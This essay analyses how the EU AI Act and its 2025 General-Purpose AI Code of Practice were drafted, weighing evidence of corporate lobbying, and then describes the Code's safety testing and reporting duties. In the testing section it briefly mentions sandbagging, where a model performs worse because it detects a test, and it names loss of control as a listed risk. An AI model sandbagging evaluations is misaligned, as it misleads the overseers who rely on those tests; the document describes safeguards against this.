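Companies had kept the term "red lines" out of an advisory document, but some of the red lines themselves also came back in the final Act. It bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. It requires chatbots to identify themselves, which is milder than banning AI that hides what it is. Autonomous weapons remain outside the Act because it does not apply to military uses.

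Other parts of the guidelines did not become law. According to EUobserver, the Commission based its 2021 proposal on only five of the seven requirements. It explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". This helps explain the gap that Oleart and Flores Moleón found between the guidelines and the Act. EUobserver doesn't trace the omission to lobbying, and a legislator could reasonably worry about fining a company for failing to promote social well-being. But the Commission could have written a narrower environmental duty instead.

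### The precedent of the disinformation code

The EU had meanwhile been testing another way to involve companies, through self-regulation with no specific law behind it. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, promising, among other things, to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that companies were applying it unevenly and that there were no adequate common indicators for checking their compliance.

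The Commission responded by asking for a stronger code, which followed in 2022. *Socio-Technical Imaginaries of AI's Role in the Strengthened EU Code of Practice* (Flores Moleón, 2025) describes this version as co-regulation between the Commission, platforms, fact-checkers, advertising agencies and others. The code was still voluntary, but signatories had to report on what they did. On 1 July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and the Commission can now use it as a benchmark when assessing whether the largest platforms comply with that law.

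Oleart and Rone call this "outsourcing" and object that the EU let platforms co-draft rules about a problem that the platforms' business model makes worse. They also give practical reasons for the choice. Disinformation can be harmful without being illegal, so the EU had a weaker legal basis for binding rules on it than on privacy. The parts of the Commission that regulate platforms were also short of resources, so handing over some of the work must have looked pragmatic.

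It is hard to say how well signatories complied because much of the evidence comes from their own reports. Flores Moleón examined the 2023 reports by Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok, using several of the headings that he and Oleart later applied to the AI Act. His article examines how the companies describe the role of AI and does not test whether their measures worked. It leaves out Twitter, now X, which withdrew from the code in May 2023 and stopped publishing regular, detailed reports.

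A company can also stay in a code and drop the parts it dislikes. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained legal weight by becoming part of the Digital Services Act framework. That month Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme. Oleart and Rone observed that doing so in Europe would violate the code, but a signatory can avoid the violation by first withdrawing from the commitment.

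A company that leaves a code must still follow the law behind it. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can consider a platform's unexplained refusal to take part in a code when deciding whether the platform has broken its legal duties. In December 2025, more than two years after X left the code, the Commission fined it €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules.

Unlike the platforms of 2018, AI companies faced a law, the AI Act, whose duties were binding before the Code was written. But Google's partial withdrawal shows a weakness in both arrangements. Companies can decline to sign if the drafters ask for much more than the law clearly requires, so the drafters have a reason to keep their demands acceptable to companies even when nobody lobbies them.

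### How general-purpose AI entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose and placed no separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model might have had to answer for training data it had never seen.

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 made this problem much more urgent, but member states had already been discussing it for about a year. Only six days after the release, the Council adopted a position that extended some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI and left the Commission to specify later how they would apply. The plan to set the details after passing the law therefore predates ChatGPT, although at that stage the Commission was supposed to set them itself rather than leave them to a code.

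The Parliament went further in June 2023. Its version would have required every provider of a "foundation model", its term for large models with many possible uses, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers would also have had to register their models in an EU database.

Negotiations nearly failed in November because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and wanted the Act to regulate their uses. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish information about their models and would face no sanctions at first.

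The start-ups Mistral AI, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had pressed for a lighter approach, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Mistral's head of EU relations was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Social Europe says he played a key role in pushing the French government to oppose regulating foundation models. He had also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, against the draft Act.

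The start-ups complicate the claim that Big Tech shaped the law. Mistral was trying to compete with the American companies, and the French government had its own reasons to want a successful French AI developer. O may have persuaded the government or just told it what it already believed. Either way, large companies would have benefited from the same exemption. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, warned in *Byte by byte* (2023) that the high cost of developing foundation models was giving a few companies near-monopoly power. In February 2024, two months after the deal on the Act, Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral.

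The agreement of December 2023 gave neither side everything it wanted. The three governments failed to keep binding duties for the models out of the law or to avoid sanctions. The Parliament had wanted risk management for all foundation models, but the final version requires it only for the most advanced ones and gives codes an important role. Negotiators had already been discussing lighter rules for less powerful models in October, before the joint paper, so the three governments may not have caused these changes.

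### What the Act settled and what it left to a code

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act contain the duties, and Article 56 lists what a code should cover.

| Duty in the Act | What Article 56 leaves to a code |
|---|---|
| Document the model and inform companies that build on it (Article 53) | How to keep this information up to date |
| Publish a summary of the training content (Article 53) | How detailed the summary should be |
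| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Which risks to consider, where they come from, and how to assess and manage them |

Article 53 also requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Until a harmonised standard is available, providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

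The Act is much more specific about documentation than about systemic risk. Its annexes list what the documentation must contain, such as a model's architecture and how its developers trained it, and the AI Office supplies a template for the summary of training content. The Act does not say how much systemic risk is too much, or which tests would show that a model is safe enough. Drafters of a code therefore had the most freedom when writing rules for the most powerful models, which only a few companies can afford to build.

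Article 56 also allows the AI Office to invite all providers of general-purpose models and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". This wording is good evidence that companies take part in regulating themselves, since legislators planned for it. But the article does not specify how much weight the companies' comments should have.

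The usual reason for leaving details to a code is that technology changes quickly. Under the Act's recitals, codes should reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can adjust the computing threshold for the most advanced models as hardware and algorithms improve. Legislators in 2023 also had little experience to draw on, as Crum argues in his defence of open-ended rules. Time was also short because the duties would apply one year after the Act entered into force, and harmonised standards usually take longer than that.

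Critics see the choice as a second chance to lobby, after the public fight in the Parliament and the Council had ended. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies used this chance to weaken the Code.

Technical change is a good reason to keep details out of the Act, but it has little bearing on who should write them. The Commission could have written detailed rules itself, with advice from independent scientists, and revised them every year. The Council's 2022 position had leaned toward this approach. As a fallback, Article 56 allowed the Commission to adopt common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, so companies could not escape detailed rules simply by blocking a code. The companies' technical knowledge is a better reason to involve them, but that reason will weaken if public authorities build up their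 own expertise.

### Counting reports of capture

Most of the evidence so far concerns individual episodes. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to map the methods of influence more systematically by searching 100 news stories for them. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and also drew on earlier research into the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They produced a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

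- **Direct influence on policy** (four mechanisms), such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations.
- **Conflicting involvement** (three), such as the "revolving door" between public office and company jobs.
- **Market influence** (four), such as recruiting small companies to oppose a rule.
- **Elusion of law** (six), such as ignoring existing laws, misinterpreting them or retaliating against whistleblowers.
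- **Epistemic and discourse influence** (ten), such as funding research, exaggerating what a technology can do, or governments repeating the industry's arguments.

The researchers drew 25 of the stories at random from a collection of 100 that they had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around four events: the AI Act negotiations of late 2023 and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers filtered search results by title, then sampled the 75 from the 181 that remained. Summaries from Birhane and colleagues and in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describe all 100 stories in the study as coming from around the four events, but the paper says this only of the Reuters stories.

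Two researchers read each story and marked the mechanisms they found. They counted 249 instances, 79 in their own collection and 170 in the Reuters stories. Eleven stories, all from Reuters, contained none. The most frequent categories were "epistemic and discourse influence" and "elusion of law". Within elusion of law, the researchers report 17% for disregarding existing laws and 14% for misinterpreting them. These percentages are apparently shares of all the stories.

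They also recorded the arguments people used to justify the industry's position, and found at least one in 49 stories. "Regulation stifles innovation" was the most common, in 16% of all stories, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Appeals to national interest and competitiveness were also frequent. Where a government had adopted the industry's framing, the most common argument was competitiveness.

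The list of mechanisms is useful because it shows how many routes to influence there are besides lobbying. The count of 249 is much less informative because it depends heavily on how many stories came from each of the two sets. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The higher figures are not surprising, since the researchers had deliberately collected stories about capture.

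The two readers also often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 stories, overlapped partly on 44 and had no match on 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped labels they could not agree on. For example, one reader had treated a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, until the team decided that coercion required an explicit threat. Discussion can correct mistakes, but given how often the readers first disagreed, another team might well arrive at a different number.

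Another problem is that the count uses a broad definition of an instance. A story about a company breaking copyright law is counted even if no official changed a rule. Lobbying is counted whether or not it succeeds, and whether the proposal is good or bad. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, capture requires a policy outcome that harms the public and results from the industry's influence. Many of the 249 instances are therefore possible routes to capture or other misconduct, not proven cases of capture.

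Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether any of these mechanisms affected regulation, and say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore needs support from other evidence.

News stories can show that a meeting took place, a former minister joined a company or an argument was common in public debate. They are a poor guide to how often influence occurs, because the most effective lobbying may never become public and journalists prefer conflict to routine. Stories from around the French summit in early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, compared with two in the earlier periods. Companies may have become more active, reporters may have become more interested, or the summit may have attracted more speeches about competitiveness.

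The study also didn't count attempts by consumer groups, trade unions or scientists to influence the same rules, so it cannot show that companies had more influence than these groups. Only some of the stories are about the EU. One sample of 26 stories covers both the AI Act negotiations and the British summit, and of the ten revolving-door cases, six were American, three were British and one was French. Comparing the final AI Act with the Parliament's 2023 text and the three governments' joint paper gives better evidence of who got what they wanted in the law.

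## September 2024 to July 2025: who shaped the Code

The Code's drafters published three drafts before the final text, so readers can compare the changes at each stage with what companies had asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl made part of this comparison in a joint investigation in April 2025. They concluded that the largest companies had better access to the drafters than other participants and used it to weaken the Code. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they had a stake in this conclusion, but anyone can check the part of their case that rests on the public drafts.

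### Thirteen experts and three drafts

The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament (MEP) Marietje Schaake and the law professor Alexander Peukert. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the thirteen wrote that the Office had selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. A week before the work began, three MEPs had questioned how the Commission was making the appointments, according to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (2024).

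The experts divided the work among four groups. One covered transparency and copyright for providers of general-purpose models broadly. The other three dealt only with the most advanced models, and covered assessing systemic risks, technical measures against them and how companies organise their risk management. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Office planned three meetings of each group to discuss the drafts.

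Participants could also comment in writing.

| Stage | Published | Comments due | General responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | 30 July 2024 | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | about 229 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | about 158 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | | |

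The experts reported the first two totals. A researcher, Mateus Carvalho, obtained the other two through a document request on AsktheEU, a website that publishes such requests. The number of responses fell by more than half between the first and third drafts, perhaps because smaller organisations ran out of time or staff. But the totals aren't fully comparable, because in the later rounds at least one working group had a separate form, which drew about 150 and then 107 responses.

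The timetable was tight throughout, for both the participants and the experts. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and the comment period for the second ran over Christmas. The experts warned that some passages might be unchanged in the second draft only because they had not yet worked on them, so an unchanged passage doesn't show that they had considered an objection and rejected it.

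### Who could speak to the drafters

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, including one on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the reported list of invited companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Fifteen of the listed companies, nearly half, were American.

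About 350 other organisations, including civil society groups, academics, publishers and businesses that use AI, had no access to these workshops. They could attend the plenaries and working group meetings, for which they submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where an audience votes on questions. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, although some participants said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not write comments during a meeting or switch on their own microphones. They could apply for a speaking slot, but sometimes had to do so before seeing the document under discussion.

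The rules also made it harder for participants to work together. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards. Participants also said they never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop and got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

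These details come from interviews with named and anonymous people, and most of those quoted wanted a stricter Code. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council confirmed that two of its officers had spoken to the investigators, and it repeated the criticism. The investigation quotes no chair or company employee on how the meetings went, and the Commission did not reply to questions before publication. COMMUNIA (2024), a participating association that defends the public domain, gave a more neutral account of the early stage. It described a working group meeting on the first draft, where other participants voiced concerns, and a survey with both fixed and open questions.

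The Commission later rejected the main charge. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a report for Euronews, Kroet quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used "the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the experts' own statement, which lists provider workshops separately from working group meetings. The companies had a channel that other participants did not. The Commission would have done better to argue that it had good reasons for giving them this channel.

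One such reason is that drafters who want to require a safety test need to know how long it takes and whether it works on an unreleased model, and a company may not want to discuss this in front of hundreds of observers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return. This justifies separate workshops but does not explain why other participants never saw the minutes.

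In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process. There were indeed roughly ten other organisations for each provider. But the participants did not vote on the text. The thirteen experts decided what went into it, so the chance to explain a problem to them directly was probably worth more than having many allies in a plenary.

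Companies also had more people to send. A source at a non-profit organisation told the investigators that large technology firms had bigger policy teams than all the civil society groups combined, and that many of those groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some observers who praised the process as inclusive also complained that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Even under identical rules, a company with a full-time team would have had an advantage over a group with one employee and two weeks to reply.

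### The consultants' business ties

The AI Office also paid the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help under a 2022 contract. According to people who dealt with them, the consultants managed contacts with participants, prepared meetings and collected questions. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. With hundreds of responses and only a few weeks between drafts, a point left out of a summary might never have reached the drafters.

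All three organisations had ties to companies that the Code would cover. In 2023 Microsoft chose Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and in late 2024 Wavestone received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

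Earlier reports said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. This may have been literally true, because a consultancy that installs Microsoft's software can be working for the customer rather than Microsoft. It would still earn more if companies bought more AI software, and might earn less if strict rules slowed those purchases.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has written about conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and that the arrangement was legal but could be a problem from a democratic point of view. He thought the important questions were whether the consultants had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two organisations did not reply. Nobody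 has produced a summary that misrepresented a comment, so the evidence shows that the consultants had an interest in the outcome, but not that they acted on it.

On 4 June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about maladministration in the EU institutions. They said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the Commission's tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their work, and the groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI.

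A 2020 case offered some support. The Commission had hired BlackRock, a large investment company, to study how banking rules should take account of environmental and social goals. The European Ombudsman found reasons for concern in BlackRock's offer but no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2020). According to the Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*, the EU later changed its procurement law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, and the Commission told its staff to apply the exclusion.

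As of early December 2026, the Ombudswoman appears not to have published a decision on the complaint about the Code's consultants. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* described three inquiries about AI open in spring 2026, none of which concerned the consultants. She may have declined the complaint or dealt with it another way.

She did decide another case about the Code. An MEP had complained that it seemed to exempt providers from some of the AI Act's rules on recording energy use. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the end of that inquiry in October 2026. It reports that the Commission had told the MEP it could only judge the Code as a whole, not amend it. If so, the thirteen experts had more control over individual clauses than their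 title of "chair" suggests, and who had access to them mattered a great deal.

### Discrimination as a systemic risk

If a general-purpose model tends to rate job applicants with foreign names lower, and thousands of companies build hiring tools on it, many of those tools may share the bias. A code can require the model's provider to look for this problem before releasing the model, or leave it to the companies that build and use the tools.

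The first draft of the Code listed "large-scale discrimination" as a systemic risk, along with cyber attacks and loss of control over a model, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, wanted a broader entry. In its submission, CDT (2024) objected to "large-scale" because drafters who focus on scale may neglect small minorities, and to covering only "illegal" discrimination because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models.

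The second draft kept both restrictions. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* explains that signatories still had to treat "large-scale illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. But the draft also had a weaker category of additional risks for providers to consider. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers for EU member states in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to move into this optional category.

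The third draft moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration". Providers had to examine such a risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest objected that the providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

The final Code also leaves discrimination off its mandatory list, granting the companies' main request but not the digital rights group's. The four risks on the list are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider could therefore still decide that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, but the Code does not require it to reach that conclusion.

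There is also a respectable legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Less capable models can also discriminate, so a lawyer with no connection to Google might conclude that discrimination doesn't fit the definition.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this interpretation too narrow and points out that one of the Act's recitals gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. A recital cannot override a definition in an article, but it can show what legislators thought the definition covered. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven MEPs who had worked on the Act objected to the change in a March 2025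 letter to the Commission, writing that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Their letter makes the narrow interpretation less convincing, although politicians can remember a compromise as closer to their own position than it was.

### Copyright checks on other people's data

AI developers collect much of their training data from the web themselves, but they also buy or download collections that others have put together. If a collection contains pirated books, a developer may train its model on them without having copied anything from a pirate website. The drafters had to decide how carefully developers should check these collections.

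The first draft asked providers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for such a dataset, according to Wolters Kluwer's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released*. The second draft was more detailed, asking signatories to make reasonable efforts to assess whether datasets complied with copyright law and, for private datasets, to seek assurances from the supplier.

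Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains that the third draft narrowed the measure on third-party datasets. Signatories now had to make reasonable efforts to obtain "adequate information" only about whether the crawlers that collected the content had obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated programs may not visit. The final Copyright chapter has no measure on third-party datasets. Its commitments cover a provider's own web crawling, compliance with rights holders' opt-outs, infringing output and complaints.

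Corporate Europe Observatory says that between the second and third drafts, obligations generally became encouragements and firm commitments became "reasonable efforts". This is somewhat misleading for third-party datasets, because the first two drafts had also asked only for reasonable diligence or efforts. The more important change was to the purpose of those efforts. A developer following the second draft had to find out whether a dataset was lawful, but under the third it had to ask only about one technical file, which would reveal little about a collection of pirated e-books downloaded from a file-sharing site.

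Meta had already trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books, including at least two by Corporate Europe Observatory. The campaign group Open Future warned that the Code's third draft would not cover the downloading of pirated books.

In their papers to member states, Google and Microsoft had objected to the earlier copyright measures, arguing that having to prove their compliance would "reverse the burden of proof". Proving compliance is difficult in practice, because a large dataset may combine millions of works and contain no record of who owns them. But writers cannot see the training data, and without a list of the works in it they have trouble proving that a company used theirs. The developer is in a better position to ask the dataset's supplier, even if the answer is incomplete.

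In the copyright section of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the expert chair and vice-chair described the change more modestly, writing that the draft kept the core elements of earlier versions in a simpler and clearer form. This may be fair for some measures, since they merged five earlier ones on web crawling into two, but it is less accurate for the dataset clause, which lost most of its content.

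The loss of the clause also has a limited effect, because the Code does not change copyright law. A court could still find against a developer that trained on pirated books, but signatories no longer promise the AI Office that they will check what they buy.

### The requests that failed

Companies did less well on other points, and so did their allies in Washington and European industry.

| Request | Third draft | July 2025 |
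|---|---|---|
| Make discrimination an optional risk | Granted | Still off the mandatory list |
| Drop due diligence on third-party datasets | Mostly granted | No measure on such datasets |
| Drop the measure on lawful access to protected works | Kept for web crawling | Kept for web crawling |
| Pause the AI Act | | Duties for models began on schedule in August |

One copyright measure became stricter in the final version. Under the third draft, signatories would have committed to reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model would produce infringing output. The final chapter commits them to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent a model from unlawfully reproducing protected training content. This change suggests that companies did not simply dictate the text.

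Meta also failed to get a Code it was willing to sign. In early 2025 it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its top lobbyist said Meta would not sign without significant changes. Chatham House reports that six months later its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, was still complaining of "over-reach". Google signed while warning that EU rules could slow AI development in Europe. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the final text was still stricter than it wanted. Complaints alone would be weaker evidence, because companies may complain about rules they can easily live with.

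In early July 2025, the heads of large European companies also asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act and the Code. Like the American companies, they wanted relief from these rules, but their commercial interests were not necessarily the same. The duties for general-purpose models went ahead, although the EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### Why the text changed

After Google and Microsoft had set out what they wanted, the third draft moved towards their position on both discrimination and third-party datasets. This order of events fits the claim that their lobbying worked. The companies' identical wording on discrimination also suggests that they coordinated, or at least copied from the same source. But the shared wording doesn't show how the experts reacted, and the papers were addressed to member states, so governments may have passed the arguments on.

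The experts may also have accepted an argument because they found it convincing, so agreeing with a company's lawyer on a disputed definition does not necessarily mean they were captured. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they mainly tried to streamline, clarify and simplify the text. A long list of risks makes a code harder to follow, and the definition in the Act gave them a reason to shorten the list.

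The threat not to sign probably had some influence. A voluntary code with no major signatories would have embarrassed the Commission, and one civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argued that the Commission was taking this threat too seriously. Companies that refused to sign would still have to comply with the AI Act, and the Commission could make the Code generally valid without their signatures.

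Political pressure also came from the United States. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to European taxes and fines on American technology companies. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act worried that this pressure and company lobbying would lead the EU to dilute the Act. In late April the Commission confirmed that the US mission to the EU had sent it a letter objecting to the Code. The letter came more than a month after the third draft, so it cannot explain the changes in that draft, but it could have affected the final text.

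The Commission had its own reasons to listen to the companies. It had made competitiveness a priority and had already dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. At the Paris summit, a week after Google and Meta had criticised the Code, the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The influence of the companies is difficult to separate from the Commission's own priorities because both favoured lighter rules. Officials who already wanted them would have needed less persuading, and a company could present its request as help with the Commission's own plans.

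The last stage is the least well documented. Participants sent their final comments at the end of March, and the experts then worked in private until the Code appeared on 10 July. During that time, the remaining measure on third-party datasets disappeared. Nemitz, a former senior Commission official, and his co-author wrote in June that a few American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Their opinion piece gave no source, so this remains an allegation, though a specific one. The day before the Code appeared, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that MEPs from several parties were protesting against the "last-minute removal" of public transparency measures and the weakening of provisions on risk.

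Records from this process could help to show whether the companies caused the changes. The papers from Google and Microsoft would matter less if most of the academics and small businesses who commented on the second draft had also asked for a shorter list of risks. The case for the companies' influence would be much stronger if only model providers had asked for it. Some companies published their views, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, in *EU AI Act* (2024). But Google and Microsoft made their requests on discrimination in confidence.

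In December 2025, five months after the Code was finished, Carvalho asked the Commission for the written comments, the workshop minutes and descriptions of the consultants' tasks. In February 2026 the Commission asked him to narrow his request to 15 documents. He replied that these were too few for meaningful research, and pointed out that the first draft alone had drawn 354 responses. The Commission later sent him several batches of files.

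## What the Code leaves to companies and what the AI Office decides

The final Code sets few numerical requirements for models. It mostly sets out the steps a provider must take before and after releasing a model, and what the provider must document and report. How much discretion companies have depends on the details of each step and on what the AI Office can do when it disagrees with a company.

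### Three chapters and twelve commitments

The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three measures under the Transparency chapter's one commitment. Signatories keep their model documentation up to date, provide relevant information from it, and protect its quality and security. The Copyright chapter also has one commitment, to a copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter contains the other ten commitments and 32 of the Code's 40 measures.

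The Code's first two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third is relevant only to the "small number" of providers with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Act identifies these models by the amount of computation used to train them. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations. A computer performing a billion billion calculations per second would need almost four months to do that many. The measure is easy to apply but only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation. A provider can therefore contest the presumption.

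Experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The experts warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider capabilities as well.

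This matters for the claim that the rules deepen dependence, because a duty that OpenAI can meet with a team of specialists could be a serious burden for a small European developer whose model has just crossed the threshold. The chapter makes some allowance for smaller signatories, which may put less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations.

### A new model, from planning to the first incident

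Suppose a signatory is training a model that it expects to write software better than any on the market. Such a model may also be better at breaking into computers. Once the company notifies the Commission that the model falls under the rules for systemic risk, it must finalise its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages such risks, within four weeks and at least two weeks before release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the company to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the Framework internally.

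The company first identifies the risks. It must include cyber attacks, which are one of the four risks on the Code's mandatory list. It must also look for other risks under five broad headings, from public health to society as a whole, such as risks to privacy or the environment, or from the concentration of power. It has to consider any relevant information the AI Office sends, but it decides which of these additional risks are systemic for its model. For each systemic risk, it then writes scenarios, such as criminals using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

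The company then decides how much risk is acceptable. For cyber attacks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. One tier might be the ability to help an amateur exploit a known software flaw, and the next the ability to attack a company's whole network without human help. The Code lets the company decide where the tiers lie and which safeguards each one triggers, but requires it to justify its choices, estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and leave a safety margin in case the tests have missed something.

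The company's own staff can then run the tests. They choose the methods, but the Code restricts this choice more than the choice of acceptance criteria. They must try at least as hard as the criminals in the scenario would to bring out dangerous abilities, and guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse because it detects a test. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

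If the model is good at attacking networks, the company has to reduce the risk. It could train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers or at first limit access to vetted customers. The safeguards have to withstand people who try to get around them. The company must also protect the model from theft, and here the Code sets an unusually specific minimum. The protection has to withstand attackers including a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company then assesses the risks again and may release the model only if it finds them acceptable.

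Independent outsiders normally have to test the model too. The company chooses them and explains its choice to the AI Office, but they can't depend on it financially or share managers with it. The company can skip this step if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without outside testers if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It then has to account for the added uncertainty when judging the risk.

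Outside evaluators gain further rights after a model's release. The company must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. Evaluators can therefore embarrass a company by publishing a bad result, but they can't stop the release.

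The company puts all of this in the Model Report. There, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's answers from each test, so that officials can form their own impression and ask for more samples if they want them.

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not have to wait for a reply. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its main reasons. Officials may therefore read most of the evidence after people have started using the model. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the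 company may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

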